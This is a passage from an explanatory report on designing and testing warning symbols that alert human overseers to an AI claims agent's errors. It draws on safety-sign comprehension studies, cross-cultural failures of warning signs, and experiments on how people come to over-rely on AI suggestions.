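score = (% certainly correct) + 0.75 × (% very probably correct) + 0.5 × (% probably correct) − (% opposite).

Suppose 50 people see the "outside the mandate" symbol. The judges rate 34 answers (68%) as certainly correct, six (12%) as very probably correct and four (8%) as probably correct. Two answers (4%) are the opposite of the intended meaning, and the other four score zero. The symbol's score is 68 + 9 + 4 − 4 = 77%. Counting only the certain answers would give it 68%, barely above the lower pass mark, while counting every answer rated at least probably correct would give it 88%, above the higher one.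 The office therefore has to choose its marking rule before it sees the results.

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this judgement, but people can guess. If a share k of people know the meaning and everyone else guesses evenly among four options, the expected score is

k + (1 − k)/4.

A score of 67% would then mean that only 56% of people knew the answer, and 85% would mean that 80% did. The wrong options also affect the score. Gungor (2023), in *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees*, gave workers four possible meanings for a skull and crossbones, the sign for toxic material. Only 22.5% chose the correct meaning, slightly fewer than guessing would produce, because 73.2% chose "danger of death". Those workers understood that the hazard could kill them, and without that option many might have chosen correctly.

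In *Methodological Issues in Testing Comprehension of Safety Symbols*, Lesch and McDevitt (2002) note that experts generally recommend open-ended questions, but they propose a modified multiple-choice test that spreads the alternatives over several trials. In the claims office, one trial might ask whether the symbol means the agent lacked permission, and a later trial might ask whether it means the overseer lacks it. Open-ended questions should still come first, because they can reveal misreadings the designer would not think to list.

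### How standardized symbols have performed

Collins and colleagues tested 87 symbols for 33 safety messages on 222 industrial employees in the United States, 201 of them men. Nearly all participants saw only one symbol for each message. They had about 30 seconds to write a short definition, and three judges marked the answers. The table gives results for some of the symbols.

| Symbol | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
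|---|---|---|
| No smoking | 96.8% | 97.9% |
| Hand caught in gears | 77.3% | 94.3% |
| Radiation | 58.5% | 65.9% |
| General warning (exclamation mark) | 51.1% | 56.4% |
| Laser | 1.1% | 25.0% |
| Biohazard | 0% | 1.2% |

For six of the 14 hazards, no symbol reached 85% correct answers, even with lenient marking. People did best with pictures that showed both a hazard and a person, and none of the seven most abstract symbols did well. An exclamation mark is the fallback for an AI sign without its own symbol, but 30% of the people who saw it in this study gave no answer.

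Small changes to a drawing could greatly affect how well people understood it. A general exit symbol with a walking figure did well, but the same image with a running figure, tested as an emergency exit symbol, got 20 to 25 percentage points fewer correct answers. More than one person in eight thought the running version meant "do not run".

People can learn an abstract symbol, though exposure alone may not teach it. The designers of the biohazard symbol chose a shape with no obvious meaning and intended people to learn it. Employees in 1982 also did poorly on the radiation symbol, even though it had been in use for many years. They did understand the circle with a diagonal slash, although a study about 20 years earlier had found that Americans did not. The slash may be better understood than the radiation symbol because people see it on all kinds of everyday signs.

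More recent studies have also found that many standardized signs fail comprehension tests. Gungor tested 22 ISO 7010 signs on 139 employees of a fibreboard factory in Turkey, most of whom had received workplace training on safety signs. Thirteen signs reached 67% comprehension, and only five exceeded 85%. The radiation sign scored 94.2%, much higher than in 1982, but the two results are hard to compare because Gungor used multiple-choice questions and tested workers in a different country.

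The sign for "machinery may start automatically" was one of the failures. It is probably the closest of the 22 to a warning about an AI agent, since it concerns a machine that acts by itself. Only 40.9% of workers chose the right meaning, while 35.0% thought the sign meant a biological hazard and 23.4% thought it meant heavy wind.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues asked 2,310 construction workers in Tehran open questions about 20 standard signs. Only "no smoking" passed the 85% mark. Seven more passed the 67% mark, and 12 failed both. The researchers made the test difficult by having experts choose infrequently used signs and by excluding workers who already knew about signs. Those conditions are closer to a new overseer's first day with an AI sign than to ordinary work on a building site.

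Given these results, people are unlikely to understand symbols for the three AI states without training. The office should expect to teach the symbols and to test overseers afterwards. It should also test some untrained people, because a temporary overseer may see the sign before anyone has explained it.

### Critical confusion

The percentage of correct answers does not distinguish people who have no idea what a symbol means from people who are confident of the wrong meaning. The second group is usually in more danger because they see no reason to ask a colleague or read the text, as a puzzled person might.

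*Workplace Safety Symbols* (Lerner and Collins, 1980) describes an earlier test of a symbol that ISO was considering for "no exit". Only 2% of people understood it, and a third thought it marked an exit or a safe area. In a fire, those people might have run into a dead end. Similarly, in the 1982 study, 6% of the people who saw one symbol for flammable material thought it meant fires were allowed, and 3% mistook the radiation symbol for a fallout shelter sign.

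The best-known example comes from the packaging of Accutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The symbol showed a pregnant woman inside a circle with a slash, and it was meant to warn women against taking the drug while pregnant or becoming pregnant while taking it. HealthDay's *A Dangerous Misconception* reports on a study in which only 21% of 97 women readily understood the symbol. Some thought the package contained a contraceptive.

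The misreading is reasonable because a slash means "no", and on a pack of pills "no pregnancy" could be an instruction to the patient or a description of what the pills do. A woman who chose the second reading might take the drug and stop using contraception, which the warning was meant to prevent. The pack also carried a written caution, but a woman who thought she understood the picture could easily skip it.

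The "outside the mandate" symbol is similarly ambiguous. An arrow leaving a ring shows that something has crossed a boundary, but not whether that was allowed. In software, an arrow leaving a shape often means "log out", "share" or "open in a new window". An overseer might therefore think the payment had gone out successfully and needed no attention.

A 5% limit also means something different in a small office, because it refers to a share of people, not a share of warnings. If one overseer in 20 reads the symbol backwards, that person may release every payment the sign was supposed to stop. In an office with only one overseer, either all the warnings work or none do.

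### How many people to test

If 43 of 50 people understand a symbol, it scores 86% and passes the ANSI mark. But another 50 people could easily give a different result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of people and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.86 and n = 50, the interval runs from 74% to 93%. The result is good evidence that more than 67% of similar people would understand the symbol, but weak evidence that more than 85% would.

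For the whole interval to be above 85%, at least 48 of the 50 people would have to answer correctly. In a test of about 200 people, 90% answering correctly would be enough.

Results close to the pass mark are common. In *Evaluation of pharmaceutical pictogram comprehension among adults in the Philippines*, several standard symbols for medicines scored 84.6%, just below the 85% pass mark. If 52 people took the test, as the percentages suggest, 44 of them understood each of these symbols, and one more correct answer would have been enough for a symbol to pass.

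Critical confusions need a separate calculation, because they are rare and a small test can miss them entirely. Suppose nobody out of n people makes one. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of 50 people makes a critical confusion, this upper bound is 5.8%, so the test does not rule out a rate above 5%. Bringing the bound below 5% takes 59 people if none makes a critical confusion, or 93 if one does. Two critical confusions among 50 people is a rate of 4%, which would pass the ANSI limit, but the true rate could be as high as 12%.

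Few offices have 59 overseers. If the claims office has 12, it can test all of them and learn how many of its current staff misread the symbol, but it cannot use that result to predict how the next 12 will do. To make that prediction, it would need to recruit people with similar jobs and training from other offices. It would also need new people for each round of testing, because anyone tested earlier has already thought about the symbol and may have learned the answer.

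### A scoring key for the "outside the mandate" sign

The key below is for a test of the red octagon and its symbol without the words. It uses the categories from the 1982 study and ISO's two questions.

| Mark | What do you think this symbol means? | What action should you take? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The agent did something it had no permission to do | Stop the payment and check what else the agent changed |
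| Partly correct | Something is wrong with what the agent did | Stop the payment |
| Wrong | This draft may be mistaken, or "an arrow leaving a circle" | Read the medical letters again, or "be careful" |
| Critical confusion | I am not allowed to stop this, or the payment has gone through correctly, or the agent has special permission | Release the payment, or do nothing |
| No answer | Don't know | Don't know |

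The answer "an arrow leaving a circle" gets no credit because it describes the drawing without giving its meaning. The 1991 protocol gave participants a similar example, a picture of a hand and gears. The poor sample answer was "gears and hand" and advised people to "be careful", while the good one explained that moving gears were dangerous and that people should keep their hands away from the machine.

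When the two answers disagree, the action should decide whether the response counts as a critical confusion. Someone might correctly write that the agent had no permission, then add that there is nothing to do because the system has already blocked the payment. That person has understood the symbol but would still let the payment go through. If the system does hold every payment until the overseer releases it, "do nothing" is safe for the moment and counts as wrong, not as a critical confusion. "Release the payment" is still a critical confusion.

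At least two judges should mark the answers without knowing each other's decisions. In Rostamzadeh and colleagues' study, the judges agreed 94.7% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. When an answer does not fit the key, the judges should agree on a rule for it before they learn which variant it came from, so that they cannot favour the drawing they like.

A separate group should see the complete sign. Its heading is "STOP THIS PAYMENT", so nearly everyone should get the action right, and the test will mostly check whether people understand the sentences below it. The phrase "without permission" might leave some people unsure whether the agent, the claimant or the overseer lacked permission. Comparing the two groups would show how much overseers depend on the words, which matters when the sign appears as a small icon in a list of claims, where the words do not fit.

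### Understanding does not ensure compliance

ISO 9186:2001 states that its method "in no way ensures" that people will comply with a warning once they understand it. It adds that compliance requires the right attitudes and motivation, and that a sign is not an easy substitute for surveillance, physical barriers or education.

A comprehension test also leaves out most of the reasons an overseer might ignore a sign, such as a queue of claims, a quota or a history of false alarms. An overseer could therefore describe the correct action in the test and still release a suspicious payment at work.

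It can be hard to tell whether a warning sign caused a change in behavior. France introduced a pregnancy symbol on medicine packs in 2017. *Did the French pregnancy pictogram change antiseizure medication use during pregnancy?* found that pregnant women did not become more likely to stop taking their epilepsy drugs afterward (stopping can itself be dangerous), but they did use less valproate, one of the riskiest of these drugs for the fetus. However, the French authorities also restricted valproate in 2018, and its use fell in other countries too, so the symbol may have contributed little to the decline.

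## Testing the sign across countries and trades

A symbol that passes a comprehension test in one claims office may fail in an office abroad, or in a hospital in the same town. People there may have learned different symbols, or may give the same symbol a different meaning. The best-known attempt to design a single warning sign for everyone was for radiation.

### The radiation sign

Researchers in Berkeley, California, created the trefoil, the three-bladed radiation symbol, in 1946. At the time, most people who came near radioactive material worked in places such as national laboratories, where they learned what the trefoil meant. Hospitals and factories around the world later adopted powerful radiation sources, and some ended up as scrap. Time (2007) reported that stray sources had killed at least 20 people and injured more than 400 over two decades.

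A scrap collector in Thailand died after finding a discarded cobalt source from a radiotherapy machine in 2000, according to IAEA Bulletin (2007), the magazine of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The source carried the trefoil radiation symbol, but he did not recognize it. Only 6% of the people surveyed in India, Brazil and Kenya recognized it.

The IAEA began its search for a clearer sign by testing 50 designs on pupils at an international school in Vienna. The pupils came from more than 80 countries, and many could not yet read. The IAEA wanted designs that children would take to mean "danger" or "bad" without explanation. Many of the children thought the trefoil was something harmless, such as a propeller, and took its yellow background to mean "be careful" rather than "danger". The IAEA narrowed the designs to five, and its member states checked these for unwanted religious, cultural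 or historical associations.

Gallup, a polling company, then showed the five designs to 1,650 people in 11 countries, including Brazil, China, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United States. Interviewers asked people how they would react if they saw each symbol. People understood that all five meant caution, but many thought the threat was AIDS, electricity, poison or traffic. Only the skull conveyed a danger of death. According to IAEA Bulletin, reactions did not differ much by country, sex, age, education or size of community. The winning design was a red triangle containing a trefoil that gives off waves, a skull and crossbones, and a running person.

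The design became an international standard, ISO 21482, *Ionizing-radiation warning* (2007). Under the standard, the sign supplements the trefoil and, where practical, goes under a device's cover, so that people see it only if they start taking the device apart.

The Gallup test measured what people said they would do, and someone who says in an interview that they would back away from a picture might act differently with a heavy piece of metal that could be worth a week's income. IAEA Bulletin gives no scores for the winning sign, so readers cannot compare its performance with the usual pass marks of 67% and 85%. The test averaged 150 people per country. Chance alone could shift a country's score for one design by about 8 percentage points either way if each person judged all five designs, or by about 18 points if each person judged only one. The test could therefore have missed moderate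 differences between countries.

No published study appears to have measured whether the sign stops people from opening radiation sources. Such a study would be difficult because few people ever see the sign and there were only 20 known deaths in two decades. Use of the sign may also be patchy. In 2007, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fact Sheet on the New International Radiation Warning Symbol* stated that licence holders had no new duty to use it. In 2023, the IAEA's *How Are Universal Ionizing Radiation Symbols Used Around the World?* still recommended the sign as a last warning in case the trefoil fails, but reported no results from its use. ISO began a periodic review of the standard in January 2026.

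The evidence on other radiation signs is discouraging. *Investigation of Radiation Safety Pictogram Recognition in Daily Life* (Choi and Choi, 2021) found that 63.3% of respondents in South Korea could not correctly identify six radiation-related ISO 7010 signs.

The new sign is meant to make people get away, not to explain radiation. Getting away is the right response even if they think the danger is electricity. This approach works only partly for AI signs. An overseer who sees a red octagon and stops the payment has done the most urgent thing, whatever they think the sign means. But the two amber signs call for different actions, so overseers would need to know more than that something is wrong.

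### Poisoned seed grain in Iraq

In the autumn of 1971, Iraq distributed about 73,000 tonnes of wheat and 22,000 tonnes of barley for planting. The seed carried a mercury fungicide that made it poisonous to eat. The suppliers had dyed it red and labelled it with a skull and crossbones and the word "poison" in English or Spanish, according to EBSCO's *Fungicide-Tainted Grain Poisons Thousands of Iraqis*, but most of the farmers could not read any language.

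Many families baked the grain into bread. *An outbreak of organomercury poisoning among Iraqi farmers* (1976) reports 6,530 hospital admissions and 459 deaths among those patients, but many other victims never reached a hospital. WHO's *Conference on Intoxication Due to Alkylmercury Treated Seed* (1974), the report of a meeting in Baghdad, describes a survey of one badly affected farming area, where the poisoning affected about 28% of people and killed about 6%.

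The foreign labels were only part of the problem. In Project Syndicate's *Iraq's Secret Environmental Disasters*, a mercury expert who went to Iraq for the World Health Organization recalls that farmers had been told to plant the grain and not to eat it. But it had arrived after the sowing season, recent harvests had been terrible, and the farmers did not trust the government. Some fed the grain to chickens or sheep and watched for weeks. When the animals seemed fine, people began to eat it too. Symptoms could take up to 60 days to appear, and according to the 1976 paper, this delay was probably the main reason the outbreak grew so large. The dye may also have given false reassurance, because washing removed it but left the mercury.

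The Baghdad conference recommended labels in the local language or dialect and "locally understood warning signs". These would have helped people who did not know what the sacks contained, but would have done much less for a hungry family that had heard the warning and thought the government was lying. A single disaster can't show how many people were in each group.

Overseers could make the same mistake as the farmers who tested the grain. Suppose an overseer doubts the "uncertain" sign, approves a few of the refusals it flags, and hears no complaints. The sign may seem wrong only because claimants might take months to win their appeals. The office could reduce this risk by having someone independently recheck a sample of flagged drafts and telling overseers within days how many were wrong.

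### Symbols that trained workers misread

The Iraqi farmers had no training in reading the labels, whereas overseers would have some. Two studies of trained workers suggest that training helps only if it covers the particular symbols.

For *Conveying Safety Messages on Agricultural Machinery* (2019), Bagagiolo, Vigoroso and colleagues interviewed 37 migrant workers on livestock farms in north-western Italy. All had passed a test of Italian and completed compulsory safety training that explained how to read pictorial signs. The researchers showed them four standard signs for farm machinery and asked what each one meant, with an interpreter available.

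| Sign | Indian workers (12) | Pakistani workers (17) | Romanian workers (8) | All 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor may roll over on a slope | 75% | 71% | 100% | 78% |
| Blades may cut off a foot | 17% | 47% | 63% | 41% |
| Read the manual before servicing | 42% | 12% | 50% | 30% |
| Drive shaft may catch your body | 8% | 0% | 63% | 16% |

No sign reached 85% overall, and only two workers understood all four. In earlier studies, the same signs scored between 84% and 94% with local people in Italy and between 58% and 90% in the United States.

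The differences in scores between nationalities may reflect other differences between the groups. The Pakistani workers had been in Italy for about a year and had less schooling than the others, which could explain some of their difficulty. But the Indian and Romanian workers had both been there for about eight years and had about 11 years of schooling, and the Romanians still scored about twice as high as the Indians on average. Farming experience does not explain that gap either, because workers with experience tended to score higher and more of the Indians had it. Bagagiolo and colleagues suggest that the signs use drawing conventions more familiar to Europeans. The groups are too small to settle the matter. For example, five of the eight Romanians understood the drive-shaft sign, which gives a 95% interval of 31% to 86%.

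Every worker recognized the exclamation mark above each picture as a warning. Like the people in the Gallup test, they knew there was some danger but often did not know what it was.

Professionals can have similar trouble. In *Assessment of the knowledge of graphical symbols*, Hermans, Monzote and colleagues (2011) asked 293 laboratory staff and students in Belgium, Cuba, Cambodia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo to write down the meaning of 18 symbols found on malaria test kits. The European standard behind the symbols described nearly all of them as self-evident to health professionals. Only three reached 67% correct answers in the combined results, and none did so in all four countries. Six symbols passed in Belgium, six in Cuba, two in Congo and one in Cambodia.

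Understanding of the "biological risk" symbol varied the most between countries. In Cuba, 94.1% of participants understood it, compared with only 8.0% in Congo. The most likely explanation is that the Cuban staff had taken biosafety training shortly before the survey. But they also had the most experience, with a median of 18.5 years compared with 4.5 in Congo, which may explain part of the difference.

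The symbol for "do not reuse", a crossed-out 2, scored 10.9%. Several participants thought it meant the test was not for children under two. Showing the symbol on a photograph of the packaging did not help, although packaging raised the scores of seven other symbols, including the ones for the batch code and the temperature limit. Testing an AI sign in its usual place on the screen should therefore give a fairer score, but the context may not correct a misreading that also makes sense there.

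### Chemical labels, colours and reading order

The Globally Harmonized System (GHS), the United Nations scheme for labelling chemicals, combines pictures of hazards with more arbitrary marks. Hermans and colleagues cite a study in Zambia in which farm and factory workers understood flame symbols better than the St Andrew's cross, an X that Europe once used for harmful and irritating chemicals. The GHS replaced the cross with an exclamation mark, which more people may recognize as a warning. But that mark can stand for skin irritation, an allergic reaction or harm from swallowing, so readers still need words to know which. A familiar picture can also mislead. A flame over a circle marks an oxidizer, a chemical that makes other things burn more fiercely, but someone who has never heard of oxidizers could mistake it for the ordinary flame symbol.

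The meaning of a colour depends on what people have learned and on what they are looking at. The Berkeley researchers first printed the trefoil on blue, which people did not associate with warnings. In Iraq, children supposedly liked the pink bread. On Chinese stock market displays, red usually means that a price has risen and green that it has fallen, the opposite of the American convention. People in Shanghai also stop at red traffic lights, so asking them what red means would not predict how they would read a red sign beside a payment. The office would have to test the sign on the payment screen.

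Shapes can have local meanings too. The proposed sign for an action outside the mandate is a red octagon with an arrow breaking out of a ring. Japan's stop sign is an upside-down triangle, and a circle in Japan often means "correct". A Japanese overseer might therefore read the octagon as a weaker command to stop and the ring as approval. Nobody has tested this, but a local reviewer could raise the problem in an afternoon, before the office pays for a full comprehension test.

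How people understand a sign with several pictures also depends on the order in which they read the pictures. In ISO 21482, the skull is on the left and the person runs away to the right, so someone who reads from right to left may see the runner first. The farm signs in Italy avoided this problem because the warning was above the instruction. Bagagiolo and colleagues tested only this vertical layout, so their results do not show how much the order matters.

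Each AI sign has a single picture, but two contain arrows. Software in Arabic, Hebrew or Urdu often mirrors the whole screen, so an arrow that points forward in English would point backward unless the software flips it too. A standard would have to specify whether to mirror the symbols, and testers would need to include people who read in each direction.

### Why signs fail and what training can fix

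These cases involve five different causes of failure.

| Cause | Example | Could it affect a trained overseer? | Can training remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person does not know the referent | Scrap collectors who had never heard of radiation | Yes, if nobody has explained out-of-distribution inputs | Mostly |
| The person has not learned the symbol | "Biological risk" in Congo | Yes, when the sign is new | Yes, if it covers that symbol |
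| The symbol already means something else locally | A crossed-out 2 read as an age limit | Yes | Only partly |
| The person cannot read the words | Spanish and English labels in Iraq | Rarely, but a second language may slow them down | No, but translation helps |
| The person distrusts whoever issued the warning | Iraqi farmers who tested the grain themselves | Yes | No |

The first two causes are the easiest to fix, because an office can teach the states and their symbols. But training that is too general may not work, since the farmworkers in Bagagiolo and colleagues' study had learned how to read safety signs and still misread the ones in the study.

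A competing meaning is harder to remove because people keep seeing it elsewhere. An overseer may learn that an arrow leaving a ring means a breach of authority, then click the same kind of arrow every evening to log out. Under time pressure, the overseer could read the warning sign as the more familiar log-out symbol. Changing the drawing would be safer than relying on training to suppress the old meaning.

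Overseers usually read well because their work is mostly reading, but many may work in a second language. "Without permission" is simple enough, but a word such as "unauthorized" may take longer to understand. Translators should translate the sign as a whole rather than word by word, so that the short heading remains a clear instruction.

Distrust could be a serious problem even among well-trained overseers. A contractor's staff in another country might suspect that the signs are there to monitor them or to let the software company shift the blame for its mistakes. The office would have to explain who sets the threshold and what happens to an overseer who follows a sign that turns out to be wrong, because further lessons about the symbol would not address either suspicion.

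### Choosing whom to test

Testers should first list the countries and professions in which people will use the sign, then treat each combination as a separate group, because nationality alone is too crude a category. Hermans and colleagues mention a study of intensive care staff in Germany and China that found no obvious cultural differences in how people understood symbols, but found that professional experience mattered. A Canadian study found that immigrants' understanding of pictures on medicine instructions depended on education and visual literacy rather than ethnicity.

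Suppose two professions in two countries take the same test and get these scores.

| | Claims officers | Nurses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 92% | 70% | 81% |
| Country B | 90% | 68% | 79% |

The sign works for claims officers but does badly among nurses. Testers who looked only at the average for each country would miss this difference, because the sign would appear to work about equally well everywhere. If they compared claims officers in country A with nurses in country B, they could not tell whether a gap came from the country or the job. To separate the two effects, they need to test at least two professions in each of at least two countries.

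A combined score can also hide a failure. If three groups of equal size score 90%, 90% and 60%, their average is 80%, which passes the 67% mark even though the third group fails it. When the groups differ in size, the combined score is

pooled score = Σᵢ nᵢpᵢ / Σᵢ nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of people in group i and pᵢ is the share of them who answered correctly. If the first two groups have 100 people each and the third has 20, the score is (90 + 90 + 12) / 220 ≈ 87%. The symbol would then pass even the 85% mark, because the testers recruited so few of the people who misunderstood it.

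In the malaria study, the "biological risk" symbol had a combined score of 42.7%, which is not representative of either the Cuban or the Congolese staff. Averages across symbols also hide differences. The 22 signs in Gungor's factory study averaged 66.6%, almost exactly the lower pass mark, but scores for individual signs ranged from 22.5% to 98.6%.

The simplest remedy is to require every group to pass, with a separate limit on critical confusions in each group. This rule needs larger samples. Suppose 90% of people in each of six groups would understand a symbol, and the pass mark is 85%. With 50 people per group, the symbol has about an 88% chance of passing in any one group, but only a 46% chance in all six (0.88⁶ ≈ 0.46). With 200 people per group, the chance of passing in all six rises to about 94%, but the test needs 1,200 people instead of 300.

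Few offices could afford that for every variant of three symbols. They could do as the IAEA did and eliminate weak designs cheaply, saving the expensive test for the finalists. A few interviews in each group would probably reveal the common misreadings. A standards body could spread the cost of the full test across the companies that want to use the sign.

The test also has to work in each language. Hermans and colleagues had local collaborators check the questionnaire by translating it back into the original language, and then help mark the answers. Some participants in Cambodia and Congo still had difficulty writing in English or French, which made their answers harder to score. Letting people answer aloud in their first language would avoid marking them down for their writing. Testers should also record each person's training, experience and schooling, so that they do not mistake a gap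 that a short course could close for a difference between countries.

If one group fails, the next step depends on how its members answered. If many said "don't know", the group probably needs training, and the testers can check this by teaching the symbol to new people from that group and testing them. If many gave the same wrong meaning, the designer should change the drawing and test the new version in every group, including those that passed, because a change that helps nurses in one country might confuse claims officers in another.

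## Testing whether the sign improves decisions

An overseer who can explain a sign may still approve the draft it is attached to. To find out whether the sign changes decisions, testers have to give everyone the same work, randomly choose who sees the sign, and compare what each group approves.

### Acceptance of right and wrong outputs

A trial needs AI outputs whose correctness the testers already know. The claims office could use old claims on which several assessors agreed, together with the agent's drafts. Some drafts have to be wrong, and some of the wrong ones must carry no sign, because every real detector misses errors. If every error had a sign, the trial would not show whether overseers become less careful when there is no sign.

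The testers then measure the share of wrong drafts that overseers accept, which is over-reliance, and the share of right drafts they accept. They need both rates because a sign that frightened overseers into rejecting half of all drafts would greatly reduce over-reliance but leave the agent of little use to the office.

Some professionals accept AI suggestions too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

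Other people accept too little of the AI's advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's right one in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept it in 487 of 569 cases (86%). A warning sign could prevent few errors among these dermatologists and might lead them to reject even more good advice.

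The dermatology figures leave out cases where the person and the AI began with the same answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that in such cases nobody can tell whether people relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Testers can separate the two by asking for a decision before they show the AI's answer, but overseers normally see that answer first, so this changes the job. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) uses a simpler measure. The AI in this X-ray study was wrong on 12 of 40 images, and the study counts every wrong final diagnosis on those 12. This is enough for a trial of a sign, because the group without the sign shows how many errors people accept anyway.

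Testers should also record what the overseer decides after rejecting a draft. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that people accepted more recommendations when the AI displayed high confidence than low confidence, but their decisions did not improve. People also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence. The overseer with the two conflicting medical letters could struggle in the same way.

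### An experiment with puzzle pieces

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, measured both kinds of acceptance in a puzzle game. A person, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four pieces and describes each piece to an AI, the Worker, which must find it among 24 similar ones. If the Helper asks for the pink spiral and there are two, the Worker may place the wrong one. The Helper cannot see the board, and the Worker often only repeats the Helper's description, so the mistake is easy to miss.

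The researchers showed recorded games to 210 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant took the Helper's role and judged a series of moves. They could accept each move, ask the Worker to undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which showed the same moves but differed in what the participant could read or see.

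| Version | What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The Worker's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Described | The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Hedged | As Described, with an expression of uncertainty on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Self-hedged | As Described, with the same expression wherever the model's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
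| Visible board | The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

People who saw only the original message could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Adding the description and well-placed hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 36%, close to the 30% among people who could see the board. The description alone accounts for about half of that fall. This supports using signs that describe the agent's action ("The agent changed the bank details") as well as how worried the overseer should be.

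The researchers used the answer key to place hedges in the Hedged version, which no real detector could do. The Self-hedged version is more realistic. It added a hedge when the model's stated probabilities were spread widely enough over the 24 pieces. Of its 42 hedges, 29 (69%) were on wrong moves, but about 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% on the 13 right moves with a hedge, but only from 57% to 41% on the 29 wrong ones. Participants distinguished right moves from wrong ones no better than with the description alone, and apparently a little worse, though that difference could be chance.

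The model's uncertainty was a poor guide partly because look-alike pieces did not increase it much. When the researchers added more of them, the model made many more errors, but it usually moved its confidence to one wrong piece instead of spreading it over several. The models also seldom asked for clarification. When they saw the board as an image, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

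The study by Poelitz and colleagues is good evidence that the same warning can help or fail depending on where it appears. They tested only sentences, so the study doesn't show whether an icon or colour, such as an amber triangle, would work as well. Participants also said what they would do about a recorded move, but didn't face the consequences of their choices.

### The error rate at which a display pays off

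Whether a display is worth having depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong. Let ΔW be the fall in acceptance of wrong outputs when the display is added, and ΔR the fall in acceptance of right ones. For each output, the display prevents eΔW wrong acceptances on average and causes (1 − e)ΔR needless rejections. If both mistakes cost the same, the display pays off when

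e × ΔW > (1 − e) × ΔR,

which rearranges to

e > ΔR / (ΔR + ΔW).

For the Hedged version compared with the Generic one, ΔR is 79.0 − 73.7 = 5.3 points and ΔW is 78.3 − 36.4 = 41.9 points. The break-even error rate is 5.3 / (5.3 + 41.9) ≈ 11%. At error rates below that, the display would cause more mistakes than it prevented.

The two mistakes seldom cost the same. If accepting a wrong output costs k times as much as rejecting a right one, the condition becomes

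e > ΔR / (ΔR + kΔW).

| Change to the display | ΔR (points) | ΔW (points) | Break-even, equal costs | Break-even, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic to Described | 0.4 | 21.2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Generic to Hedged | 5.3 | 41.9 | 11% | 1.2% |
| Generic to Self-hedged | 18.9 | 28.1 | 40% | 6% |
| Described to Hedged | 4.9 | 20.7 | 19% | 2.3% |
| Described to Self-hedged | 18.5 | 6.9 | 73% | 21% |

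The result for the Self-hedged version depends on the baseline. Compared with the Generic message, it breaks even when 40% of the AI's moves are wrong, so it looks like a success in this game, where 64% were wrong. But most of that benefit came from the description. Compared with the description alone, the hedges break even only at a 73% error rate, so if both kinds of mistake count equally, they did slightly more harm than good even though the AI was usually wrong. A trial's control group should therefore get everything except the feature under test.

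If 10% of the claims agent's drafts are wrong, adding well-targeted hedges to a description would be worthwhile as long as a wrong acceptance does at least 2.1 times as much harm as a needless rejection. That seems likely, since a needless rejection only gives the overseer some extra reading, while a wrongly refused claim may deprive someone of months of income. For the poorly targeted hedges to be worthwhile, a wrong acceptance would have to do at least 24 times as much harm.

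These thresholds are rough. The 4.9-point loss between Described and Hedged could be due to chance, and if the true loss were 10 points, the break-even rate at equal costs would be 33% instead of 19%. The calculation also assumes that acceptance rates stay the same when the error rate changes. People who see mostly good drafts would probably accept more drafts of every kind, so the office has to measure both rates on its own work before using the formula.

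### Symbols and confidence displays on the road

The closest thing to an AI warning icon in a behavioural test is a schematic drawing of an uncertain face. In *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) put drivers in a simulator with a highly automated car and other tasks to do. Some drivers saw the face on the instrument panel when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers had more time left before a collision than drivers without the symbol. They also knew more about the system's fallibility, but trusted it more.

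In *Automation Transparency* (2019), Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues wanted a display with more levels and thought small differences between facial expressions would be hard to read, so they drew a beating heart with a number beside it. The heart rate rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as fog thickened, because fog makes a car's sensors less reliable, and the screen turned red for half a second at each increase. Thirty-four people rode in a simulated car at 70 miles an hour for 20 minutes while doing a visual search task on a tablet. Half the design compared people who had the display with people who didn't. Near the end, in thick fog, a stopped vehicle blocked the lane and the car gave the driver seven seconds to take over.

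| | With the heartbeat | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Closest approach to a collision | 2.8 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds (difference not significant) |

Drivers with the heartbeat did not react significantly faster, but they swerved less, probably because they already knew what was around them. They had moved about a fifth of their attention from the tablet to the road and instruments as the fog thickened, while the other group had not changed its behaviour.

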